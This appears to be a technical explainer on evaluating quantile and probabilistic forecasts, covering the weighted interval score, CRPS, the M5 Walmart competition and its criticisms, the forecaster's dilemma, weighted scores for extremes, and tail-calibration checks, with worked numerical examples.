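An improper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. The FluSight influenza contests used one up to their 2018–19 edition. Each forecast's score was the logarithm of the total probability it assigned to the bin that occurred and the bins close to it.

Suppose there are three equally likely bins, and the score is the log of the total probability given to the bin containing the outcome and one neighbouring bin on each side. An honest forecaster scores ln 1 = 0 if the outcome falls in the middle bin and ln(2/3) = −0.41 if it falls in either outer bin. A forecaster who puts all her probability on the middle bin scores 0 every time. Higher scores are better, so the rule rewards her for hiding her uncertainty.

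Bracher and colleagues note that FluSight's ordinary logarithmic score was not proper either. The organisers made it improper by cutting it off at −10, because a forecaster who gave the outcome no probability would otherwise have scored minus infinity.

### The interval score and the WIS

The interval score is a proper score for one central interval. If the interval has nominal level 1 − α and runs from l to u, its score is

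(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

The second term is zero if the outcome is inside the interval. The penalty for each unit outside it is 4 points for a 50% interval, 40 for a 95% interval and 200 for a 99% interval.

As with the pinball loss, the expected score is lowest when the ends of the interval are the correct quantiles. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by 2/α whenever the outcome lies above it, so the expected changes cancel when the probability of a higher outcome is α/2.

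The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × interval score over all K intervals] / (K + ½).

Suppose demand at the shop turns out to be 180 units. That is above the 50%, 67% and 95% intervals but inside the 99% interval.

| Interval | α | Width | Distance outside | Interval score | Score × α/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 32 | 72 | 320.0 | 80.0 |
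| 67% | 0.33 | 48 | 62 | 423.8 | 69.9 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 119 | 9 | 479.0 | 12.0 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 195 | 0 | 195.0 | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to 162.9. The median was off by 90 units, and adding half of that, 45, brings the total to 207.9. Dividing by 4.5 gives a WIS of 46.2 units.

### The same score from pinball losses

The WIS can also be calculated directly from the nine quantiles.

| Level | Quantile | Pinball loss when demand is 180 |
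|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 41 | 0.005 × 139 = 0.7 |
| 0.025 | 52 | 0.025 × 128 = 3.2 |
| 0.165 | 70 | 0.165 × 110 = 18.2 |
| 0.25 | 76 | 0.25 × 104 = 26.0 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 0.5 × 90 = 45.0 |
| 0.75 | 108 | 0.75 × 72 = 54.0 |
| 0.835 | 118 | 0.835 × 62 = 51.8 |
| 0.975 | 171 | 0.975 × 9 = 8.8 |
| 0.995 | 236 | 0.005 × 56 = 0.3 |

Before rounding, the losses add up to 207.9, the same total as before. Their average is 23.1, and twice that is 46.2.

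The two calculations agree because the pinball losses at an interval's two ends always add up to α/2 times its interval score. If the outcome is above the interval, for example, they add up to

(α/2)(y − l) + (1 − α/2)(y − u) = (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u) = (α/2) × [(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u)].

If the outcome is inside the interval, the two losses add up to (α/2)(u − l), which is again α/2 times the interval score. The median's pinball loss is half its absolute error. The sum in the WIS formula is therefore the sum of all 2K + 1 pinball losses. Dividing by K + ½, half the number of quantiles, gives twice the average pinball loss.

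### Width, underprediction and overprediction

The middle expression in the formula above splits the score into a part for width and a part for the miss, and each unit outside an interval adds one to the miss. The shop's demand was 72, 62 and 9 units above the three intervals that missed, and the median adds 45. Dividing the total of 188 by 4.5 gives an underprediction part of 41.8. The widths contribute 4.4 and overprediction contributes nothing. If demand had been 60, the width part would still be 4.4, overprediction would be 9.1, and the WIS would be 13.5.

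Averaged over many forecasts, this split helps explain why one forecaster does better than another. Bracher and colleagues compared two models' one-week-ahead forecasts of the percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness in 2016–17. KCDE, which estimates the distribution from past data without assuming a standard shape, had an average WIS of 0.25 percentage points, while SARIMA, a standard seasonal time series model, had 0.35. Their intervals were about equally wide, but SARIMA had larger penalties for misses. SARIMA's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes and KCDE's covered 100%, so ranking the models by how close their coverage was to 80% would have put SARIMA first, despite its worse WIS.

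### Approximating the CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates a full predictive distribution by integrating the squared difference between its distribution function F and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. It also equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels from 0 to 1. The WIS replaces this integral with an average over the listed levels, so it approaches the CRPS as the number of equally spaced levels grows.

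The CRPS and the WIS are both in the units of the outcome, and both reduce to the absolute error if the forecast puts all its probability on one value. Across 26 influenza models, Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the CRPS and a WIS based on 23 quantiles.

With the shop's nine levels, the WIS approximates the CRPS poorly. If demand is 180 and probability is spread evenly between the stated quantiles, the CRPS is about 68, compared with a WIS of 46.2. Four of the nine levels lie in the outer 5 percent of the distribution, where pinball losses are usually small, which lowers the average. The WIS is still a proper score for these nine quantiles, but it can't be compared with a CRPS or with a WIS based on other levels.

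### When two proper scores disagree

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome, while the WIS and the CRPS depend on how far the forecast was from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues constructed two forecasts, F and G, for which this difference reverses the ranking. Both are negative binomial distributions, a common choice for counts that vary a lot, and the outcome is 190.

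| | Forecast F | Forecast G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 31.0 | 26.8 |
| 0.95 quantile | 118 | 128 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −9.37 | −9.69 |
| WIS (lower is better) | 103.9 | 87.8 |

F has the better logarithmic score because it gave the outcome a higher probability, about 1 in 11,700 compared with 1 in 16,200 for G. But G's quantiles were generally closer to 190, so it has the better WIS.

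If the forecasts are for hospital beds, the WIS ranks them more sensibly, because a hospital that prepared for the 0.95 quantile would have been 62 beds short with G and 72 short with F.

The logarithmic score is better suited to finding which model makes the observed data more probable. Bracher and colleagues also accept that it may be the better choice if a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences. In the 2016–17 influenza contest, two models with good central forecasts but tails that were too light did fairly well on the WIS and the CRPS and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score.

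The logarithmic score is calculated from the probability a forecast gave to the observed outcome, which a set of quantiles doesn't supply. Interpolation gives a reasonable estimate between two quantiles, but beyond the outermost ones the estimate depends on an assumed tail. Even perfectly calibrated 98% intervals for 50 states would miss one outcome a week on average, and such misses can dominate the average logarithmic score. This is a strong reason to use the WIS when forecasts are given as quantiles.

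The two kinds of score also favour different forecasters in real data. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) converted the quantile forecasts of 50 leading M5 teams into full distributions and ranked them by each score. The logarithmic score favoured forecasters with high variance, and the CRPS favoured those with low variance. Both scores are proper, so a forecaster who knows the true distribution gets the best expected score by reporting it. Real forecasters don't know it exactly, and the two scores differ in how they rank imperfect forecasts.

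### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

The average score can be split in a second way, which separates how reliable a forecaster's numbers are from how much she knows. For a forecast of one quantile, the calculation needs three average pinball losses from the same record:

- the loss of the forecasts as stated,
- the loss after recalibrating them with the line that best predicts the outcome's quantile from the stated quantile, and
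- the loss of the best constant forecast, which is the same number every day.

Miscalibration is the amount by which recalibration lowers the loss. Discrimination is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts beat the constant. It measures how well the forecaster tells high-demand days from low-demand ones. Uncertainty is the constant's own loss, which is the same for all forecasters. Therefore

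average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

The shop's forecaster who ignores the calendar has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so her score equals the uncertainty. Her colleague who accounts for the day of the week also has no miscalibration, but her discrimination lowers her score.

Meteorologists have used such decompositions for decades, but there was no established test of whether two forecasters differ in one of the parts. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) introduced tests of equal miscalibration and equal discrimination. The tests account for error from both the limited number of forecasts and the estimation of the recalibration line. Dimitriadis and Puke chose a straight line over isotonic regression because isotonic regression can overfit and its sampling error is harder to work out.

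They applied the method to daily forecasts of the 0.01 quantile of returns on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to 2022. The HAR model uses price movements within each day, GARCH uses daily returns, and historical simulation takes the quantile of the past 250 days' returns. The last column gives the p-value of a calibration test.

| Model | Average score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
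| HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
| GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

The uncertainty is 5.579 for all three. HAR and GARCH were significantly more accurate than historical simulation, but the test rejected their calibration and did not reject that of historical simulation. A regulator who looked only at calibration could therefore approve the least accurate model and reject the best one. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that the Basel rules give banks an incentive to use less accurate models in this way. HAR's miscalibration is also easier to fix than historical simulation's lack of information. Recalibrating HAR with hindsight would lower its loss by at most 0.270, but no straight-line recalibration could supply the information that historical simulation lacks.

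Testing the parts separately can also reveal differences that a test of the total score misses. For American inflation, professional forecasters usually have better scores than consumers, but the difference is typically not statistically significant. Dimitriadis and Puke found that the two groups were similarly calibrated and that the professionals were significantly better at discrimination. In simulations where only one part differed, their tests detected the difference more often than a test of the total score did. The tests can be conservative, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

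### Averaging over series of different sizes

The WIS has the same units as the outcome, so large series dominate an average over many series. If a chain averages the WIS of a shop that sells 90 units a day and a warehouse that ships 9,000, the shop hardly affects the result. Bracher and colleagues defend this weighting for epidemics, because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse error than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Longer horizons can also dominate the average, because their scores vary more, so it helps to report each horizon separately.

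Dividing each error by the outcome would remove the units but would also make the score improper. The same error would count for more on days with low demand, so forecasters would score better by stating quantiles that are too low. A divisor fixed before the forecast period begins is safer.

The M5 competition divided the pinball loss by the average absolute day-to-day change in historical sales. This is the average error of a naive forecast that tomorrow's sales will equal today's. As *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) explains, the calculation starts with each product's first sale, so the zeros before its launch don't count. If the shop's demand changes by 25 units on an average day, its average pinball loss of 23.1 becomes a scaled loss of 0.92.

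The scaled losses still have to be averaged. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* weights every series equally, which suits a comparison of methods for a typical product. M5 used weights based on sales revenue, which had a large effect on its results.

### The M5 uncertainty competition

M5 ran from March to June 2020 and had one track for point forecasts and another, the uncertainty track, for quantile forecasts. The data included prices, special events and up to 1,941 days of sales for each of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin. Teams in the uncertainty track had to forecast nine quantiles for each of the next 28 days.

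They did this for 42,840 series at 12 levels of aggregation, from one product in one store up to Walmart's total sales in the data. Quantiles of product sales don't add up to quantiles of total sales, so each level needed its own forecasts. A full entry contained almost 10.8 million numbers. According to Makridakis and colleagues, the nine quantiles were enough to describe the complete distributions, but the quantiles don't show the shape of the outermost 0.5 percent on each side.

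The official measure was the weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL). For each series, it averages the scaled loss over the 28 days and nine quantiles, so it is half of a scaled WIS. Each of the 12 levels has equal weight, and a series' weight within its level is its share of revenue over the last 28 days of the historical data. The single series of total sales therefore counts as much as the 30,490 series for individual products in individual stores combined. The top nine levels contain 154 series but carry 75 percent of the weight.

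### The winning methods and their margins

The winning team, Everyday Low SPLices, had a WSPL of 0.154. GoodsForecast came second with 0.159, 3 percent higher. *Forecasting with trees* (2021) reports that decision-tree methods dominated the top ranks of both tracks. Most teams used LightGBM, which builds many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. GoodsForecast used it for point forecasts and derived the quantiles from histograms.

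Nasios and Vogklis (2023), whose team placed third, described their method in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*. They combined LightGBM models and neural networks into a point forecast for each product and store. They used this forecast as the median and multiplied it by a fixed factor for each quantile, choosing the factors to minimise the WSPL over the last 28 days of the historical data.

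| Series | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 0.890 | 0.973 | 1 | 1.027 | 1.143 |
| One store | 0.848 | 0.964 | 1 | 1.036 | 1.186 |
| One product, all stores | 0.249 | 0.795 | 1 | 1.218 | 2.041 |
| One product in one store | 0.005 | 0.446 | 1 | 1.884 | 4.066 |

The 99% interval for total sales ran from 11% below the median to 14% above it. For one product in one store, it ran from almost zero to four times the median.

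Fixed factors are a crude method for individual products because they give a steady seller and an erratic one the same relative spread. The point forecasts were also closer to means than medians, since most of the underlying models were trained to predict the mean. For a product that sells nothing on most days, the mean is above zero but the median is zero. Nasios and Vogklis therefore gave the factors only 20 percent of the weight at this level and gave the other 80 percent to quantiles of the product's own recent sales. Combining several models had already raised their rank by almost 90 places, and this correction then moved them into a winning place.

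*A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that finished sixth of 909 with a WSPL of 0.162, without using machine learning. The team gave each product's daily sales a negative binomial distribution whose mean followed recent sales, adjusted for the weekday, the month, holidays and the dates of food-aid payments. They simulated 10,000 possible futures for each series and read the quantiles from them. This simple model had the best score of all entries at the level of individual products in individual stores, which matters most for restocking shelves. The teams ranked above it must have gained their lead at higher levels of aggregation.

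### Results by aggregation level and quantile

*Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition* (Chen, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) examined the forecasts at each aggregation level and quantile level and compared the results with theoretical predictions. The sixth-placed team published a similar breakdown of its own scores. The table compares those scores with the scores of two of the organisers' benchmarks, exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

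| Series | Number | WSPL | Improvement on exponential smoothing | Improvement on ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.081 | 42% | 49% |
| By state | 3 | 0.097 | 39% | 34% |
| By store | 10 | 0.119 | 30% | 27% |
| By category | 3 | 0.102 | 33% | 31% |
| By department | 7 | 0.121 | 31% | 28% |
| By state and category | 9 | 0.120 | 33% | 29% |
| By state and department | 21 | 0.142 | 29% | 30% |
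| By store and category | 30 | 0.141 | 23% | 21% |
| By store and department | 70 | 0.175 | 15% | 13% |
| By product | 3,049 | 0.304 | 2% | 6% |
| By product and state | 9,147 | 0.274 | 7% | 8% |
| By product and store | 30,490 | 0.264 | 12% | 13% |

These figures imply an overall WSPL of about 0.205 for both benchmarks, so the winner's score was about a quarter lower. Most of the sixth-placed team's improvement came from large aggregates.

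The lower scores at the top of the table partly reflect the scaling. Total sales follow a strong weekly cycle, which a good model can predict but the naive forecast in the denominator can't. That makes the denominator large and the scaled loss small. Daily sales of a single product are mostly noise, which no model can predict.

The improvements were smallest for products by state and across all stores, possibly because De Rezende and colleagues added up the simulated sales of different stores as if they were independent. If a product's sales tend to rise and fall in several stores at once, the resulting intervals are too narrow.

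The improvements also varied by quantile level.

| Level | Improvement on exponential smoothing | Improvement on ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.025 | 25% | 22% |
| 0.165 | 29% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 22% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 17% |
| 0.835 | 19% | 14% |
| 0.975 | 24% | 13% |
| 0.995 | 29% | 23% |

The improvement at the 0.995 quantile was larger than at the median, but at the 0.005 quantile it was only 5 percent. A shop that buys stock for its busiest days would care about the gain at the 0.995 quantile and could ignore the one at the 0.005 quantile.

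### Criticisms of the competition

**Weak benchmarks.** The organisers' benchmarks assumed normal errors. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, objected that this makes no sense for small counts, because it can produce fractional or negative quantiles. He tested six methods designed for counts. The best one used the quantiles of a product's past sales on the same weekday. For individual products in individual stores, its WSPL was 0.310, compared with 0.264 for the best entry, so it was competitive with many of the top 50 teams. It did badly at higher levels, and its overall score was 0.428. Kolassa concluded that the competition's results hold up against more suitable benchmarks. He was surprised that ARIMA seemed to beat his methods even for individual products, which suggests that following recent changes in sales may matter more than treating them as counts.

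Walmart is an unusual retailer because it relies on permanently low prices and runs few promotions. Kolassa argues that this makes its sales easier to forecast and favours simple methods. In the point forecast track, only 7.5 percent of teams beat a basic version of exponential smoothing. However, *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* found only minor differences between the M5 series and those of two grocery retailers, Corporación Favorita and a Greek supermarket chain. It compared the statistical features of the series and didn't test whether the same methods would win elsewhere.

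Team rankings in the M5 competition could change considerably depending on which products or days were scored. In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) repeatedly split the products into two random halves and ranked the same teams on each. With the official measure of the point forecast track, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.29 for the top five teams and 0.56 for the top 50. The correlation between rankings on the first and last 14 days of the test period was −0.14 for the top 50. When forecasts were scored for individual products in individual stores, the correlation was 0.93 between random halves and 0.74 between the two periods.

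The instability came mainly from giving a few large aggregates so much weight. Hewamalage and colleagues didn't test the WSPL, but it uses the same weights and a similar scaling, so its rankings are probably unstable too. A lead of 0.005 over a single 28-day period is therefore little evidence that the winner's method is better than the runner-up's. The success of tree-based methods is a safer conclusion, because it rests on many teams' results. The weights also affected who won, since the entry with the best average rank across the series finished 13th.

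A proper score encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters want the best expected score. The M5 competition rewarded only the top places, so a team gained nothing by finishing 20th instead of 50th. Kolassa points out that this encourages more variable forecasts, which have a better chance of an exceptionally good result, though he thinks teams mostly do this unconsciously. He also thinks tree-based methods have succeeded too consistently for this to explain their results.

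Kolassa also doubts that better quantiles save retailers much money. Of 929 products at one European retailer, only 18 percent could be ordered singly, and the most common pack size was 12 units. Depending on the method, between 73 and 90 percent of the 0.975 quantiles he calculated for M5 were 6 units or less. If a store has no stock and must order in packs of eight, forecasts of 4 and 6 lead to the same order, even though their pinball losses differ. Accuracy matters more during promotions, when sales can be much larger than a pack, but Walmart runs few of them. Kolassa calls for studies that combine forecasts with real pack sizes and delivery schedules.

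## Checking the extreme tail

An average score depends mostly on ordinary days, so a manager who worries about the busiest ones may decide to judge forecasters only on days when demand exceeded, say, 171 units. This favours anyone who predicts a rush every morning, because their false alarms all fall on days she ignores.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The public often judges forecasters this way. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter because they had not warned the public. Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues argue in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2017) that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy, and even the most skilful forecaster can look incompetent.

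They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, with a variance of 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with a variance of 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and stated the correct distribution around it. The "unconditional" forecaster stated the same overall distribution every time. The "extremist" also knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives the forecasters' scores for all outcomes and for the highest 5 percent; lower scores are better.

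| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all | Mean absolute error, top 5% | CRPS, all | CRPS, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. An extreme outcome usually combines a high predictable part with an unusually large surprise, and an honest forecaster can't include the surprise in the forecast. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's median is 0.67 on average, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's is 3.17, only 1.17 too high. If nearly all the variation were predictable, the perfect forecaster would also be the best on extreme outcomes. The dilemma is therefore worst for quantities that are hard to predict, such as economic growth and earthquakes.

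Choosing cases by their outcome makes a proper score improper. If a proper score is multiplied by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, the density with the best expected score is proportional to w(y) × g(y), where g(y) is the true density. Counting only outcomes above a threshold sets the weight to 1 above it and 0 below, so the best forecast is the true distribution with everything below the threshold removed.

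Suppose the shop's nine quantiles are correct every day and the tail is exponential above 171 units. If the manager scores only days with demand above 171, a median forecast of 199 scores best, although the true median is 90.

The same reversal occurs in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared forecasts of American inflation from 1985 to 2011. For the current quarter, a model whose coefficients and volatility changed over time had a better CRPS (0.143) than a simple model with constant volatility (0.167). But in the 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, the simple model looked better (0.214 compared with 0.236). Selecting only these quarters also made all four models in the study seem better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

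### Weighted scores

A proper alternative keeps every day in the evaluation and gives more weight to the part of the forecast that concerns high demand. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. For each value z, the squared term scores the forecast probability that demand will be z or less. The weight depends on z and not on the outcome, so the score remains proper. With w(z) = 1 above 171 and 0 below, a forecaster who predicts a rush on a quiet day still pays for the probability she put above 171.

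The next table compares the average threshold-weighted CRPS, in units of demand, of an honest forecaster and an alarmist who states the cut-off distribution above 171 every day. The assumptions are the same as before.

| Days | Honest forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Demand above 171 | 39.4 | 20.2 |
| Demand 171 or less | 0.01 | 20.2 |
| All days | 1.0 | 20.2 |

The alarmist scores better on the busiest 2.5 percent of days but much worse overall. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score also restored the correct ranking, at 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist.

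*Beyond the record* (2026), a study of AI weather forecasts, describes an equivalent calculation that raises every value below the threshold to the threshold, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computes the ordinary CRPS. Two forecasts that differ only below 171 therefore get the same score, so the CRPS of the original values is still needed to judge the rest of the distribution.

The quantile-weighted CRPS puts its weights on probability levels instead of values. For the shop, this means multiplying each of the nine pinball losses by a weight chosen in advance, with larger weights for 0.975 and 0.995. The weighted score is proper because each pinball loss is. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) considers this version generally less useful, because it emphasises parts of the forecast distribution rather than particular outcomes.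 That is a good reason to prefer thresholds for heat warnings, or for a van that holds 140 units. But a shop's costs determine the level of the quantile it should order, so weighting by level suits its decision better, and this method needs only the quantiles.

At very high thresholds, weighted scores can favour a forecast that puts too little probability in the tail. If demand never exceeds the threshold during the test period, each forecaster is penalised only for the probability she put above it, and one who called such demand impossible gets a perfect score. If 236 is the true 0.995 quantile, demand has a 61 percent chance of never exceeding it in 100 independent days. Lerch and colleagues simulated samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail and compared two imperfect forecasts. As the threshold rose, statistical tests favoured the better forecast less often and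 the one with the lighter tail more often.

Emphasising the tail doesn't create more evidence about it. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to all the data. This is nearly the same as comparing their ordinary logarithmic scores. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores did not consistently detect the better forecast more often than unweighted ones, even in simulations designed to favour weighted scores.

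### A dispute about AI weather forecasts

The choice of score can determine whether AI or physics-based models appear better at forecasting extreme weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared single-value forecasts of record heat, cold and wind in 2022 from three AI models and a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The physics-based model tended to do better when scoring covered only the records that occurred, while the AI models generally did better on weighted scores.

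The AI models predicted extremes too rarely, so most of their penalties came from misses. The physics-based model predicted extremes more often, and most of its penalties came from false alarms. Scoring forecasts only on observed records ignores those false alarms.

One of the weighted scores, a threshold-weighted squared error, has the opposite emphasis. With a threshold of 35°C, the penalty is 1 if the forecast is 34°C and the observed temperature is 36°C, but 3 if the forecast is 36°C and the observed temperature is 34°C. Biegert and colleagues note that the score arguably favours AI models, because it is consistent for the mean, which is also the target of a model trained on squared error. They found that the differences came mainly from miscalibration, not from how well the models distinguished extreme cases from ordinary ones. A ranking of single-value forecasts is therefore weak evidence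 of which model provides more information about coming extremes.

### What proper scores can't detect

A forecast can have the best score under a proper scoring rule and still have the wrong tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

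Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail. Mix them to get M = (1 − λ)G + λH, where λ is a small positive number. Far enough out, H dominates the mixture, so M has the wrong tail however small λ is. Write S(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when outcomes follow G, with lower scores better. If outcomes followed M, a proper score would make M at least as good a forecast as G:

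S(M, M) ≤ S(G, M).

Outcomes from M come from G with probability 1 − λ and from H with probability λ, so this means

(1 − λ) × S(M, G) + λ × S(M, H) ≤ (1 − λ) × S(G, G) + λ × S(G, H).

S(M, H) can't be lower than S(H, H), so rearranging gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ / (1 − λ) × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The left side is the penalty for stating the wrong tail. The bracket on the right doesn't depend on λ, so the penalty shrinks to zero as λ does.

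For the CRPS, M's penalty is exactly λ² times H's. Suppose the shop's true distribution has the exponential tail, and H scores 10 units worse than the truth. With λ = 0.01, M scores only 0.001 units worse, compared with an average CRPS of about 17. That difference is too small to detect in any realistic record. But if H assigns a probability of 1 percent to demand above 1,000 units, M assigns it a probability of 1 in 10,000, when the true probability is about 3 in 100 billion.

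Using several scores doesn't solve the problem. Allen and colleagues considered a collection of proper scores that could separate G from every heavier-tailed forecast by some fixed margin. They proved that if the true distribution were any heavier-tailed H, the largest penalty in the collection for forecasting G would be infinite. Such a collection could show that a tail was wrong, but it couldn't rank two wrong tails, which is the main purpose of a score.

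These results concern the limiting shape of the tail and don't prevent scoring a quantile at a fixed level below 1. The pinball loss at level 0.995 is still lowest on average at the true quantile. In the example, if H puts 5 percent of its probability above 236, M's 0.995 quantile is about 240 instead of 236, so the wrong tail would make little difference to a shop that orders at this level.

Brehmer and Strokorb similarly note that in practice people usually want a high quantile or an expected shortfall, and use the limiting shape only to estimate it. Expected shortfall can be scored only together with the quantile beyond which it is averaged. A 99% interval can therefore be scored in the ordinary way, although a limited record may contain too few extreme outcomes to tell two forecasters apart. The theorem matters more to an insurer or a dam builder, who has to extrapolate far beyond the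 data.

### Tail calibration step by step

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly by testing whether extreme outcomes occur as often as forecast and whether, when they do occur, they are as large as forecast.

1. Choose a high threshold t without looking at the outcomes in the test.
2. Check occurrence. For each case, the forecast probability of exceeding t is 1 − F(t). Add these probabilities over all cases and compute

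 occurrence ratio = number of outcomes above t / sum of the forecast probabilities.

 The ratio should be close to 1. A higher value means that the forecasts gave extreme outcomes too little probability.

3. Check severity. For each outcome y above t, compute

 z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

For an outcome y above t, z is the forecast probability that an outcome above t would be no larger than y. If the forecasts are right, the values of z are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

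For the shop, let t be 171. If demand is 236, then z = (0.995 − 0.975) / 0.025 = 0.8, because the forecast gives demand an 80 percent chance of being at or below 236 when it exceeds 171. The forecast tail is too light if too many z values are near 1, because the excesses are then larger than forecast, and too heavy if too many are near 0.

A single plot can combine the two checks. For each u between 0 and 1, it shows the combined ratio, which is the number of outcomes above t with z ≤ u, divided by the same sum of forecast probabilities. This ratio should equal u, so the curve should follow the diagonal. The curve's height at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio.

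Using z avoids a problem that arises with a fixed distance above t, such as 10 units. If we compared the true and forecast probabilities that an outcome above t exceeds t by at most that distance, both would approach 0 as t rises if the tails are heavy, and 1 if they are lighter than exponential. The difference between the probabilities would therefore vanish even if the tails were very different.

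Strictly, tail calibration requires the combined ratio to approach u as t rises towards the highest possible outcome. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025), which builds this requirement into model fitting, notes that any practical check uses a finite threshold.

### Why both checks are necessary

The alarmist passes the severity check because her distribution above 171 has the same shape as the true one, so her values of z are evenly spread. But she gives demand above 171 a probability of 100 percent, when the true figure is 2.5 percent. Over 400 days, she expects demand above 171 on all 400, but it occurs on about 10, for an occurrence ratio of 0.025. Allen and colleagues prove this in general for a forecast tail that equals the true one multiplied by a constant c. The constant cancels from z, so severity is correct for any c, while the occurrence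 ratio is 1/c, with c equal to 40 for the alarmist.

The reverse happens with their "misinformed forecaster". In a simplified version, wet and drier days are equally common. Rainfall is exponentially distributed, with a mean of 10 mm on wet days and 2 mm on drier days. The forecaster knows both distributions but tosses a coin to decide which to state.

Rain exceeds 20 mm on 13.5 percent of wet days and almost never on drier ones, which comes to 6.8 percent of all days. The average forecast probability is also 6.8 percent, because the coin picks each distribution equally often, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But nearly all rainfall above 20 mm comes on wet days, when the average excess is 10 mm. On half of those days, the forecaster states the drier distribution, whose average excess is 2 mm. As a result, about 37 percent of the values of z are above 0.9, instead of 10 percent.

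In the original example, the average rainfall can take any positive value instead of just two. Higher thresholds then select days with higher averages, but the forecasts don't change with the average. In the limit, the values of z are concentrated entirely at 1, even though the occurrence ratio stays exactly 1.

### Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee tail calibration

A forecaster can have correct coverage at every level and still fail in the tail. Allen and colleagues show this with a version of the unfocused forecaster, whose biases cancel. The outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster tosses a coin and forecasts a uniform distribution, either from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 2. Coverage is correct at every level when averaged over both results of the toss.

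At a threshold of 0.9, however, the true probability of an exceedance is 10 percent, while her two forecasts give 5 and 55 percent. Their average is 30 percent, so the occurrence ratio is 0.33. Severity is wrong too, because z cannot exceed 0.09 after the second forecast. Ordinary coverage misses these errors because it counts outcomes relative to quantiles that move with her bias, while the tail check uses the same threshold every time.

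Autocalibration implies tail calibration, but it is hard to check directly. It is more practical to repeat the tail checks within groups defined by information available beforehand. Checking weekends separately would catch the shop's forecaster who ignores the calendar, because weekend demand exceeds 171 more often than she forecasts.

### Rain in central Europe

Allen and colleagues applied these checks to forecasts of rain and snowfall, made one day ahead for 112 stations in 2017 and 2018. The dataset has 81,548 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. They compared four kinds of forecast:

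- the 51-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts
- the same ensemble smoothed into a logistic distribution
- a statistical correction (EMOS) that produces a logistic distribution
- the same kind of correction with a generalised extreme value distribution, which, like the generalised Pareto, can have a heavier tail.

All three continuous versions moved any probability below 0 mm to 0 mm. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of past measurements, so about 2,400, 800 and 400 outcomes should exceed them.

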